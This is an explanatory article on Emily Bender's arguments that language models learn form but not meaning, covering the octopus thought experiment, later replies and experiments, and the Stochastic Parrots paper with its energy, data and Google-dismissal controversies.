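# Emily Bender's critique of language models: meaning, form, stochastic parrots and AI hype

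## Why Bender and Koller say meaning cannot be learned from text alone

Emily M. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of how companies, researchers and journalists describe artificial intelligence, especially language models, the programs at the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT. She argues that a system trained only on text learns the form of language but not its meaning, that readers supply the meaning they find in its output, and that the people who build and report on such systems overstate what the systems do. She first made the argument about meaning in a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany. A year later she co-wrote the paper that introduced "stochastic parrot" as a name for language models. She has since taken her case to a wider public in a podcast and a 2025 book, both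 with the sociologist Alex Hanna.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, whatever its design and however much text it gets. The paper won the Best Theme Paper award at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It reports no experiments. Bender and Koller reason from definitions and thought experiments, so much of their argument depends on how they define "language model," "meaning" and "understanding."

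### What a language model learns to do

Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings of text. The program gets a passage with a word missing, assigns a probability to each candidate word, and then adjusts its internal numbers slightly to make the correct word more probable next time. It repeats this over millions or billions of words. Engineers call this stage pre-training, though CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* cautions that the full story of how such models work is more complex. The chatbots of 2026 contain a language model in this sense, but their developers also train them in other ways and connect them to tools, so an argument about pure text predictors does not automatically apply to them.

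Bender does not object to language models as components of larger systems. In *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*, a 2021 interview on the podcast Gradient Dissent, she gave speech recognition as an example. The component that processes sound may be unable to distinguish "recognize speech" from "wreck a nice beach." A language model ranks the first as the more likely string, and the program prints it. This ranking does not require understanding what the words mean.

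The way people described BERT, a language model from Google, bothered Bender. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *BERT* and trained it on two tasks, using text from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion). In the first task, they picked out 15 percent of the word pieces in a text, hid most of them, and had the model restore the originals. In the second, they showed it pairs of sentences and had it judge whether the second had really followed the first, which was true half the time. Developers could then adapt BERT to a particular job with labeled examples, and the adapted versions set records on eleven language tasks. Devlin and colleagues wrote that they used the sentence-pair task to train "a model that understands sentence relationships."

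Google used the word "understand" when it built BERT into its search engine in October 2019. *Understanding searches better than ever before* gave examples of "BERT's ability to understand the intent behind your search." One was a search about whether a Brazilian traveling to the United States needs a visa. The old system had returned pages for Americans going to Brazil, but the new one took account of the word "to." Google also acknowledged that when asked which state is south of Nebraska, BERT's best guess was a community called South Nebraska. In *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How*, Abril (2019) reported in *Fortune* that Google was using AI that can "better understand natural language."

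Bender kept arguing on Twitter with people who made the same claim about language models in general. She told Gradient Dissent that she and Koller wrote their paper hoping to end those arguments, but that it didn't.

### Form, intent and conventional meaning

The form of the sentence "It's cold in here" is whatever one can observe of it, such as the characters on a screen, the bytes that encode them, or the movements of a speaker's tongue and lips. Its communicative intent is what the speaker wants to convey or achieve by saying it. A dinner guest may want the host to shut the window, while a tenant on the phone may want the landlord to fix the boiler. In both cases the conventional meaning is that the temperature is low where the speaker is, because that is the sentence's meaning in English regardless of who says it.

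Bender and Koller write these connections as relations, which are simply sets of pairs. Let E be the set of all expressions, I the set of communicative intents and S the set of conventional meanings (they also say "standing" meanings). Then:

M ⊆ E × I

C ⊆ E × S

E × I contains every possible pair of an expression and an intent. M contains only the pairs in which the expression can be used to evoke the intent. It includes "It's cold in here" paired with the wish to have the window shut, but not the same sentence paired with the wish to know when the train leaves. C pairs expressions with their conventional meanings in a given language. When Bender and Koller say "meaning" without qualification, they mean M. Understanding is recovering the intent i from the expression e, as the host does when she works out that the guest would like the window shut.

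The guest starts with an intent and picks a sentence whose conventional meaning, given by C, suits it. To work out the intent, the host reconstructs that meaning and combines it with what she knows about the room, the open window and the guest. Sometimes the listener has to infer nearly everything. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, in which a photographer asks someone "to do a Napoleon for the camera." No dictionary lists that sense of the name, so the listener has to think of the portraits of Napoleon with his hand tucked into his coat.

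Communicative intents and conventional meanings both involve things outside language. Intents can be about windows and boilers, bank accounts, or worlds that exist only in the speaker's imagination. Conventional meanings need an interpretation, such as a way of checking whether a sentence is true in some model of the world. Not everyone would define the terms this way. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) grants that the argument is convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning, but not under all of them. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that whether meaning can be learned from text alone depends on whether meaning is only reference.

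With the definitions in place, the argument is short. Reduced to its steps, it runs:

1. The training data of a language model consist only of form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. To learn such a relation, a learner needs evidence about what lies outside language and how the forms connect to it.
4. Form alone does not provide enough of that evidence.
5. Therefore a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, and so cannot understand.

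Most of this is true by definition or close to it. The contestable part is the claim that form provides too little evidence. People produce text because they have something to say, and the text carries traces of what they had in mind, so a sufficiently good learner might conceivably work backward from those traces. The paper uses thought experiments to argue that this is hopeless.

Bender and Koller's argument has two precedents in philosophy. In John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules in a set of books. The room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle argued that nothing inside it does. Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, from 1990, is the question of how symbols can connect to things rather than only to other symbols. He compared it to learning Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary.

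Searle supposes that somebody has already built the system, while Bender asks how a system could ever learn. Her thought experiment is a larger version of Harnad's dictionary. She told Lukas Biewald, the host of Gradient Dissent, to imagine himself in the Thai equivalent of the Library of Congress, with access to any book in Thai, and asked whether he could learn the language. He thought he probably could. Bender replied that the promising first steps, such as finding an illustrated encyclopedia or recognizing the cover of *Curious George*, all bring in something besides Thai text.

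### The octopus on the cable

The octopus story leaves out the pictures and the familiar covers. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and type to each other using telegraphs and an undersea cable left by earlier visitors. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English at first and cannot see either island, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict B's replies to A with great accuracy. It also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts, and may conclude that they are sometimes interchangeable. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

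Bender and Koller make the octopus as clever as anyone likes so that nobody can blame its failures on stupidity. If it goes wrong, the fault must lie in what it had to learn from. (The animal was a dolphin at first. Bender says octopuses are more entertaining, and that a dolphin's surroundings are a bit too close to ours.)

For a while the deception works. A and B mostly exchange small talk, and the octopus has heard plenty of it. In the slides for the conference talk, which Bender reused in the University of Washington's *Neural language models* lecture, a remark about a pretty sunset gets a reply about lava lamps. Such messages keep someone company. They have to fit what came before, and the octopus can manage that from patterns alone. It has no sunset to look at and does not know that the word refers to one. If a reply is slightly odd, A can assume B is being silly.

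Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends instructions for building one and asks how B got on with it. The octopus cannot try it out, because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. At best it can tell that the message resembles earlier ones about mangoes and nails, which B used to answer with praise. So it sends "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be pleased, because she assumes that a person wrote the message, reads the words with their ordinary English meanings, and concludes that B has looked at her design and likes it. According to Bender and Koller, A alone attributes meaning to the reply, and the octopus understood neither her instructions nor its own answer.

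In the last message, A says that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. Bender and Koller remark that the octopus would fail at this point, if the bear did not eat A before she noticed the deception. A useful answer requires connecting the words "stick" and "bear" with actual sticks and bears, and working out what sticks might do to a bear. A can't turn encouragement or another stock reply into a plan, however generously she reads it.

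Bender and Koller tried the scene on GPT-2, a text predictor OpenAI released in 2019. They typed in A's plea for help with the bear and the sticks, and the model continued with "You're not going to get away with this!" The reply fits roughly the right sort of story, but it is little evidence that something is impossible in principle, since a bigger model might do better. Today's chatbots, which use bigger models, respond to such a plea with sensible advice.

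Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would not learn meaning however long it eavesdropped. People constantly form new intents about a changing world, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That is a fair objection to a learner that memorizes, but they assume there is nothing between memorizing replies and grasping what the words refer to. Much of the later experimental work on language models looks for something in between.

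In the Gradient Dissent interview, Biewald raised a different objection, asking why the octopus couldn't figure out catapults by listening. He had learned a good deal of mathematics from words, about things he had never seen, and he had graded blind students who reasoned well about shapes. Bender agreed that people learn about unfamiliar things through language all the time, but said they can do so because they already have a language, whose conventional meanings they learned in contact with the world and with other people. The octopus "never got that initial grounding." Her position is therefore narrower than it can sound, since it allows a learner to understand "coconut" without experience of coconuts, as long as the learner's language connects to the world somewhere.

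### Running Java and counting dogs

To help in the bear scene, a correspondent has to reason and improvise as well as know what the words mean, and many fluent speakers of English would have no good advice about bears. Bender and Koller therefore added two tests that isolate the learning of meaning.

One thought experiment uses the programming language Java. A program's meaning is easier to define because it doesn't depend on moods or hidden purposes. Bender and Koller take it to be the function from inputs to outputs that the program computes. They imagine a model of any type, trained for any length of time on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. The model sees only the code, with no compiler and no sample inputs and outputs. Someone then gives it a program, possibly one from the training data, and asks for the result of running it.

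In the other test, the model trains on a large amount of English text and, separately, on a large number of photos, with no captions or anything else to link the two. The tester then shows it a picture of dogs and asks how many of them are jumping, which the model should answer with a number. Or the tester explains that Kim looked at the picture and said "What a cute dog!" and asks what is cute, which the model should answer by identifying a region of the photo.

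A slide from the talk includes the objection "That's not fair!" and the reply that the tests are indeed unfair, because the training data don't connect forms to what they are about. A programmer who knows the meaning of Java can say what a program will do, and a speaker who knows the meaning of English can answer a question about a picture. By this argument, a system trained only on text cannot learn to do either from its data.

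These cases are simpler than the octopus, which makes them easier to attack. The photo test rests on the intuition that a learner cannot match up two collections with no links between them. But the collections might have similar internal structure. If "dog" relates to "cat" and "leash" among the words much as pictures of dogs relate to pictures of cats and leashes, a learner could use that structure as a clue. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the numerical representations of words in language models do map onto those in vision models. The important question for the test as Bender and Koller set it is how many matched pairs of words and pictures a learner needs to find that mapping.

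### Evidence from BERT and from infants

The paper cites a study of BERT as evidence that models can score well without understanding. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) used a test in which the model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses the assumption that links them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong option is that all of them do. BERT's best run got 77 percent right, compared with about 80 percent for people without training in the task.

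This seemed too good, since answering the item takes some knowledge of monopolies and search engines. Niven and Kao found that the correct option contained the word "not" more often than chance would predict, and that other common words were similar clues. When they showed BERT only the two options, without the claim or reason, it still reached 71 percent. They then added a mirror image of every item, reversing the claim and swapping the right and wrong options, so that each telltale word appeared equally often in right and wrong options. BERT's best score dropped to 53 percent and its average to 50, no better than guessing. Niven and Kao concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension."

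Their result shows that a benchmark score can be a poor guide to what a model has learned, and it seriously weakened the claims made in 2019. But it concerns one small dataset and one model with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is tiny by current standards. It can't establish that systems trained on text are bound to fail such tests.

Bender and Koller use evidence about infants to answer another argument, that babies learn a language just by hearing it and machines might do likewise. In *Is speech learning 'gated' by the social brain?* (2007), Kuhl describes an experiment that she, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu first reported in *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (2003). Nine-month-old American infants attended twelve sessions over four to five weeks in which Mandarin speakers read books and played with them. Afterward they could distinguish two Mandarin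 sounds that English does not use, and did so as well as infants of the same age in Taiwan. Infants who saw the same speakers on television or heard recordings of them did no better than a control group that had heard only English.

Bender and Koller take this as a sign that interaction is essential and connect it with research on joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and each knows that the other does. Children seem to learn words faster when joint attention goes well. The Mandarin experiment fits their account less well than it first appears, because the infants were learning to tell sounds apart, which is a matter of form in the paper's own terms. Kuhl also left open why the live sessions worked. A person in the room may have given the infants more information, for instance by looking at the toy she was naming, or may just have kept them more alert. If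 alertness explains the result, we can learn something from it about how babies respond to television but not much about software, because a program's learning doesn't depend on staying alert.

### What the paper concedes

Bender and Koller write that the language model BERT has probably learned a potentially useful but incomplete reflection of meaning. Words with related meanings occur in similar contexts, so a system that tracks contexts will pick up similarities in meaning. The octopus, too, has learned something that A's and B's intentions helped to shape. It can tell that the words "coconut" and "mango" occur in similar contexts without knowing that either refers to a fruit one can throw.

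The thesis also does not apply when the training data include more than form, such as captioned photos, to the extent that the photos show what the speaker was talking about. Bender went further on Gradient Dissent, saying that a voice assistant that sets a timer on request has "to a certain extent" understood, because its training connected words to something external that they had to match.

Labeled data are a harder case. Some datasets pair two sentences with a tag indicating that the first entails the second, but the tag is also a string. Bender and Koller allow two readings. Either the system learns to spot entailment without understanding the sentences, or the people who defined the tag have supplied a signal beyond pure form.

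Colleagues raised a similar objection to the Java test, pointing out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that state what output another program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these. They add that its developers would first have to equip it to recognize and interpret unit tests, which would amount to partial grounding. A good part of the argument depends on whether a model could discover the role of unit tests from the code alone, and researchers can test this.

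Bender and Koller make their riskiest concession about translation. Shortly before they wrote the paper, researchers had begun building translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller say that if such systems ever became as accurate as those trained on human translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion that meaning cannot be learned from form. They add that their conclusion could still hold if accurate translation turned out not to require understanding either language.

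## Replies to the argument and what experiments on models show

Replies to Bender and Koller's paper began during the conference where they presented it, and many of the people replying were arguing about different questions. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, reviewed the discussion and separated the disputes. Some people rejected the paper's definition of meaning. Others set the definition aside and asked how much a clever enough learner could recover from text. Many treated the octopus story as a test and tried to show that a current model could pass it.

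On Michael's reading, Bender and Koller meant the octopus to illustrate what is missing from a model's training data, so passing the exam settles little. Their general claim about behavior is that a learner trained on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test," and no single success can refute that, since someone can always propose a harder test. The disputes about the definition and about learning from text are more substantive.

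### Does meaning need a world?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, conclude that a term like "postage stamp" gets its meaning mainly from its place among other concepts. You pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. If a country issued stamps made of clear glass, or stamps too small to see, people who know the word would accept them as stamps, even though they didn't learn the word from such objects. Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. If it is right, a model has much of the meaning of "stamp" once its internal states for stamps, letters and payment are related in the right way. It would also follow that nobody can tell from the training data alone which meanings a system has. This contradicts Bender and Koller, who argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

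Piantadosi and Hill also list terms that have a meaning but refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine." These examples weaken the 2020 definition less than they suppose, because it requires a link to communicative intents, which can concern imaginary things, and doesn't require an object for every word. They hold that a model's sentences express an intended meaning, which its internal states supply, and they think large models probably also do some implicit planning about what a sentence will achieve. They also grant that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut," since it could not pick one out.

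Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, goes further and follows the linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as the totality of what people say and write. On this view, using "justice" correctly requires only mastering its connections to "fairness," "law" and thousands of other words. But Mańczak held that we can define most words, though not all, using other words, because the definitions would eventually become circular. He took the meanings of the remaining words to be self-evident, and Bender would ask where those meanings came from.

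*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) asks whether a model's words are about anything, leaving aside what the model has learned. If ants crossing the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," they have said nothing. Suppose a logic student called Luke then texts the same sentence, having read it in a one-line article that is his only source on Peano. Luke has said something false about Peano, because it was Gödel who proved this. Luke's knowledge can't explain how he refers to Peano, since his one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. He refers to Peano because he picked up the name from people whose use of it leads back to the man. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this account of reference, known as externalism. In one of Putnam's examples, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms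 when they say "elm."

A model trained on Luke's article gets the name from the same people. Whether the model's use of the name refers to Peano depends on whether the model belongs to their linguistic community, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have a decisive argument that it does. They also note that Bender and Koller asked a different question, whether a model can learn the relation between words and the world. Both sides could be right, because a model's sentence might be about Peano without any help from the reader even if the model has learned nothing that connects its words to him. That would count against Bender's view that readers alone supply the meaning, but not against her claim about learning.

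### How far text can take a learner

Michael imagines an octopus that has worked out, from conversation alone, where every color word lies on scales such as light to dark and warm to cool, but doesn't know what "light" or "warm" means. When it comes ashore, A shows it examples of the two ends of each scale. The octopus can then pick out lavender, although nobody has shown it that color. Michael says it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land." Bender said in the conference chat that a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle use the structure of language to get a long way.

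Some evidence suggests that models can connect words to the world with little grounding. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study in which a text-only model recovered much of the geometry of color space, and another in which models needed only a few grounded examples to match their words to real colors and directions. If models can learn most of this structure from text, Bender's thesis applies only to the last step, linking that structure to the world.

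Program code may itself contain some evidence of what it means. When a test states what f(x) should equal, a model has to work out what f does to x to predict the rest of the line. Michael points out that nobody needs to tell the model that such lines are special.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized this idea mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their imaginary learner can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context and always gets a true answer, which is more help than real text offers. It succeeds if, after a finite number of questions about each expression, it can tell which expressions have the same value in which contexts.

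Sums are an easy case, because 2+6 has the value 8 wherever it turns up. Merrill and colleagues call such a language strongly transparent. If v(e, κ) is the value of expression e in context κ, and v(e) its value standing alone, then in every context where e is allowed:

v(e, κ) = v(e)

They prove that the learner always succeeds with these languages, using a slow but simple method. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals 2+6. The string 8 is the first to get a yes, so the learner represents 2+6 by the position of 8 in the list. It represents 6+2 and 4+4 by the same position, and two expressions share a position exactly when they have the same value. The method therefore groups 2+6 with 8, but it doesn't connect either of them to eight coconuts.

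The method can fail when values depend on context. The paper's counterexample is a family of small Python-like languages containing a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Each program contains a number n and a function that checks whether n is less than M. The learner must determine whether this function always gives the same value as True. Suppose it asks about n = 1, n = 10 and n = 1,000, and the answer is "same" each time. M could be infinite or 1,001. However many "same" answers the learner gets, some finite M fits them all, and the function would return False once n reached that M.

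Merrill and colleagues think this strengthens Bender and Koller's argument about code. The result is narrow because the proof requires the learner to make no errors across infinitely many contexts. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty questions for a limit of a million. A person limited to the same questions would also fail if n had no upper limit, so the proof depends more on the evidence being finite than on anything peculiar to machines. Merrill and colleagues add that they have not proved anything about natural languages.

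*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) studied the question with real models, training them only on expressions in a strongly transparent logical language. The models learned to compare and evaluate the expressions consistently. They did substantially worse when the transparency was removed and everything else stayed the same.

### A robot on a grid

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) tested whether a model that learns to write programs also keeps track of what they do. The programs steer a robot around an eight-by-eight grid with five commands, such as "move" and "turn right." Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each on five random grids. Each training text listed the five starting grids and the five results, written as symbols, followed by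 the program. They trained a model with 350 million parameters to predict the next symbol in these texts. When they gave it new sets of grids, 92.4 percent of the programs it wrote produced the right results.

The training text never showed the grid partway through a program. Jin and Rinard trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to predict three things from the model's internal numbers as it wrote: the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The most powerful type of probe averaged 82.3 percent across the three.

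A probe might score well even if the model stores only a list of the commands so far, because the probe could learn to work out the rest. To test this, the researchers changed what the commands meant, making "turn right" mean "move," for example, and trained new probes to predict where the robot would be under the altered rules. A list of commands should work equally well for either set of rules. The powerful probe's score fell to 76.1 percent, and a simpler probe's fell from 79.1 to 66.7, so some of the information about the robot was in the model. The evidence is less striking for a milder change that only swapped left and right, which lowered the powerful probe's score by 1.7 points.

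Every program came with inputs and outputs, so the experiment tested the case that Bender and Koller had conceded as partial grounding, not their Java test. They had assumed that developers would need to equip the learner to interpret unit tests. Jin and Rinard did not do this for their model, and it turned out to be unnecessary, at least for a toy language whose examples always appear in the same layout, unlike the much messier code on GitHub.

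### Languages that nobody speaks

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested whether models could follow an instruction's meaning when it conflicted with familiar word patterns. They described invented languages in plain English, gave no sample output, and chose rules whose correct results look unlike ordinary text. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen with its step-by-step thinking on and off, OLMo, and a base version of Llama, trained only to predict text. Each of these five settings produced 50 outputs per rule.

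One comparison gave models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. Some prompts asked for an ordinary English story, and others asked for a story in a new language built from those pairs. A model that only echoed its prompt would use the pairs about equally often in both. For GPT-4o, the median share of rare pairs was 0.2 percent in the English stories and 57 percent in the invented-language stories. Llama hardly used the pairs in either, and the difference could be due to chance.

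The hardest task was a translation with about 17 rules, in which the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with thinking had a median score of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and both OLMo and Llama had 0. Llama did better on other tasks. Its output scored higher than random strings on an easier translation, and it produced less similar verbs when the instructions asked for a second verb unrelated to the first.

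Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that they have refuted the "strong" stochastic parrot hypothesis, which they define as the claim that word co-occurrence and similar surface patterns can explain everything a model does. The Llama results matter most for Bender and Koller's thesis because the other models had training beyond text prediction. Llama's results were the weakest, but a weak result from a base model is hard to interpret. A base model continues documents, and almost any text can come after an instruction in a document. Michael raised this problem about GPT-2 in 2020, warning that a model may fail a task because the prompt didn't bring out what it had learned.

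### One request, three systems

A user looking at a web page might write, "The button is too small." The sentence describes a button, but the user wants someone to enlarge it. Under the 2020 definition, a system understands the sentence if it can infer that wish from it, which requires having learned how such sentences connect to things outside language.

A text-only model is trained on many complaints like this one, and on many replies in which somebody changes a width from 40 pixels to 80, so it can write such a reply itself. By the 2020 definition it does not understand the complaint, because it was trained only on text and has never been shown a button. Piantadosi and Hill would still say it captures much of the meaning.

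An image-and-text model has also trained on pictures with captions, so it can find the button in a screenshot and compare it with the text beside it. In May 2026 Bender conceded that such models can be said to meet the definition, in a very thin way. One possible reason to call it thin is that a captioned picture can show what "button" and "small" apply to, but not that people who complain about a button usually want it changed.

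A coding agent edits the page, runs the code, measures the button and tries again if the width is still 40 pixels. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents by this cycle of acting, observing the effects and adapting to them. Running a program provides evidence about its meaning that is missing from the Java test. The running program determines the results, so they carry information about the world that a stored document can't, even though they may reach the model as text and a skeptic could call them more form. The agent has weaker evidence about what the user wants. It can confirm that the button is now 80 pixels wide, but it needs another message to find out whether the user is happy.

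### Can evidence count against the argument?

Bender also said in May 2026 that the claim is an argument, not an empirical hypothesis. That fairly describes its core, because no experiment can refute a definition. If meaning requires a link to something outside language, a system that has seen only text has necessarily missed something. But the premise that text contains too little evidence to recover that link is an empirical claim about text, and Bender and Koller drew testable predictions from their argument.

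They predicted, for instance, that simple arithmetic was beyond "any pure LM," after GPT-2 had failed at it. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave their prompts to GPT-3, a larger text predictor, in the same year, and it got the sums right. With some coaxing, it also gave reasonable advice about the bear. Michael doubts that the bear advice means much, because the National Park Service's advice on bears was probably in GPT-3's training data. The arithmetic prediction was wrong, and the one about unit tests failed in Jin and Rinard's small world.

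Other predictions are less settled. The strict form of the Java test uses code without any examples of what it does, and none of these experiments met that condition. On translation, Piantadosi and Hill cite work from 2017 that aligned words across languages without using known word pairs. This gives the critics some support, but the accuracy was below the level that Bender and Koller said would trouble them.

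Success on a test doesn't prove understanding either. Michael recalls that in 2015 someone asked Leora Morgenstern what to conclude if a statistical system passed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that she had helped propose. She answered that it would not be "the test we thought it was." Systems later scored over 90 percent, and researchers did find flaws that made the test easier than intended. Yet Michael warns that if skeptics always give this answer, no evidence can change their minds. An argument that no evidence can count against also doesn't help predict which tasks a system will fail.

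### Where researchers stand

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people working in language technology in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Respondents split almost exactly in half on whether language models understand language. The survey took place months before ChatGPT came out, so it records opinion before chatbots became a mass product.

A more recent exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* shows how linguists and researchers in neighboring fields now disagree. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend language models as a source of insight into human language. The journal put the manuscript online in July 2025 and later published it with 25 commentaries.

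*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) calls the models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and need vast amounts of data to analyze strings of words. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, report that models often learn languages with unnatural structures as easily as real ones. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, accepts language models as tools but thinks calling them cognitive models adds to hype. Dingemanse and Cuskley (2026), in *For robust research, center values, not technology*, find the models interesting but object to building a field around any new technology.

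Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, disagrees and attacks Bender by name. Lupyan calls the "stochastic parrots" label an insult to people's intelligence, because it implies that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users can't tell competent language from parroting. This is a weak reply, because Bender argues that people readily find sense in fluent text. Lupyan makes a better argument against critics who fault models for drawing bad sentence diagrams, pointing out that a five-year-old can't draw them either but still uses language very well.

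Much of the exchange concerns whether models resemble human speakers, which doesn't settle whether they understand. A system might learn grammar quite differently from a child and still grasp what people mean. In their response, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) criticize a "String Statistics Strawman," the idea that models can't be linguistically competent because they are statistical and learn from strings. This only half describes Bender and Koller, who object to learning from strings alone but not to statistics, at which the octopus in their thought experiment excels.

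## The Stochastic Parrots paper and what its central phrase claims

A year after Bender and Koller asked what a language model can learn, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether researchers should keep making such models bigger, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, had led Google's AI ethics research team with Margaret Mitchell, who also worked on the paper. The fourth author, Angelina McMillan-Major, was a doctoral student at Bender's university.

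Models were growing fast at the time. BERT was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, which Google announced a little over two years later, used 745 gigabytes and had 1.57 trillion parameters, more than 4,000 times as many as BERT. The paper describes drawbacks that tend to grow with size and recommends that researchers weigh them before they start building. It doesn't name a size at which a model becomes too big.

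### Energy, data and documentation

The paper's best-known emissions figure comes from an earlier study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, who estimated that one training procedure for a translation model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. That procedure included an architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs, so the figure does not represent the emissions from training a single language model. They estimated that training the smaller version of BERT took about as much energy as a flight across the United States.

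The 284-tonne estimate was also far too high. Google had run the original search, and in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, put its emissions at 3.2 tonnes. Strubell's group, working outside the company, had assumed that the search used full-size models, when it used small ones, and that it ran on ordinary hardware in an average data center.

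Models have grown a great deal since then. The French company Mistral reported in 2025 that training Mistral Large 2 and running it for 18 months had caused about 20,400 tonnes of emissions. In the same year, Google put the median text request to Gemini at 0.24 watt-hours, which is tiny, although people make a great many requests. Bender and colleagues had warned that running a model might eventually use more energy than training it. They also asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or flooded parts of Sudan to bear the effects of a warming climate when developers weren't building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. This concern about fairness doesn't depend on the 284-tonne figure, though its importance depends on the size of the emissions.

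The paper argues that even a huge collection of web text leaves many people out. OpenAI assembled GPT-2's training text by following links that Reddit users had posted. A 2016 survey found that 67 percent of Reddit's US users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. This is only indirect evidence, since Reddit users choose the links but other people write most of the pages. Surveys of Wikipedia editors found that only 8.8 to 15 percent were women or girls. GPT-3's developers later filtered a much larger crawl of the web by keeping pages that resembled GPT-2's training text. Another team removed every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly related to sex. Bender and colleagues expected this to remove many pages by and for LGBTQ people.

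Bender and colleagues call the resulting problem "documentation debt." Developers who don't record where their text came from save work at first, but later the collection is too large to document. If they then discover that their model associates disability with negative words, as researchers found BERT did, they can't easily tell which texts are responsible or what to replace them with. The paper comes closest to answering the question in its title when Bender and colleagues propose that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as that budget covers.

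In January 2021 the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who had read "Stochastic Parrots" before the conference, argued that it was wrong to focus on model size, because a small model trained on the same text would pick up the same prejudices. He also objected that the paper took a political position without saying so. In his view, Bender and her co-authors wanted models to reflect the world as they thought it should be, while other researchers might want to model language as people use it.

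Documentation debt partly answers Goldberg's point about size, since a small collection is easier to describe, but developers can leave a small collection undocumented too. On politics, "Stochastic Parrots" does say that building contested definitions, such as what counts as sexual harassment, into software is "necessarily political." Its better reply is that web text isn't language as people use it either, because of who writes on the web and what the filters remove. That reply doesn't settle whether a researcher should correct the imbalance or just report it.

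### The dispute at Google

The paper was famous months before the conference. In late 2020, managers at Google told Gebru to withdraw it or remove Google employees' names. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they objected to, and wrote that she would work out a date to leave if the company would not meet her conditions. On December 2, Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she hadn't resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline. He said it fell short of the company's standard for publication and ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

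Bender's web page of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, includes three stories from that December. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, saying she had violated its code of conduct and security policies. The paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether." The published version discusses smaller models and efforts to save energy, though it relies on the 284-tonne estimate. Dean co-wrote the correction to that estimate.

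### How readers find sense in text that nobody meant

When a friend texts "usual place at seven?", you know which café she means because you have been there together and she knows you remember. Bender and her colleagues argue that all conversation works roughly like this. Speakers rely on knowledge they share with the listener, and each side keeps track of what the other believes and wants.

Readers do the same with writers they have never met. Someone who sees an unsigned "Please don't feed the ducks" notice will imagine a park keeper and assume the keeper has a reason. The reader builds a partial picture of the writer, including what the writer probably takes for granted, and uses it to interpret the words.

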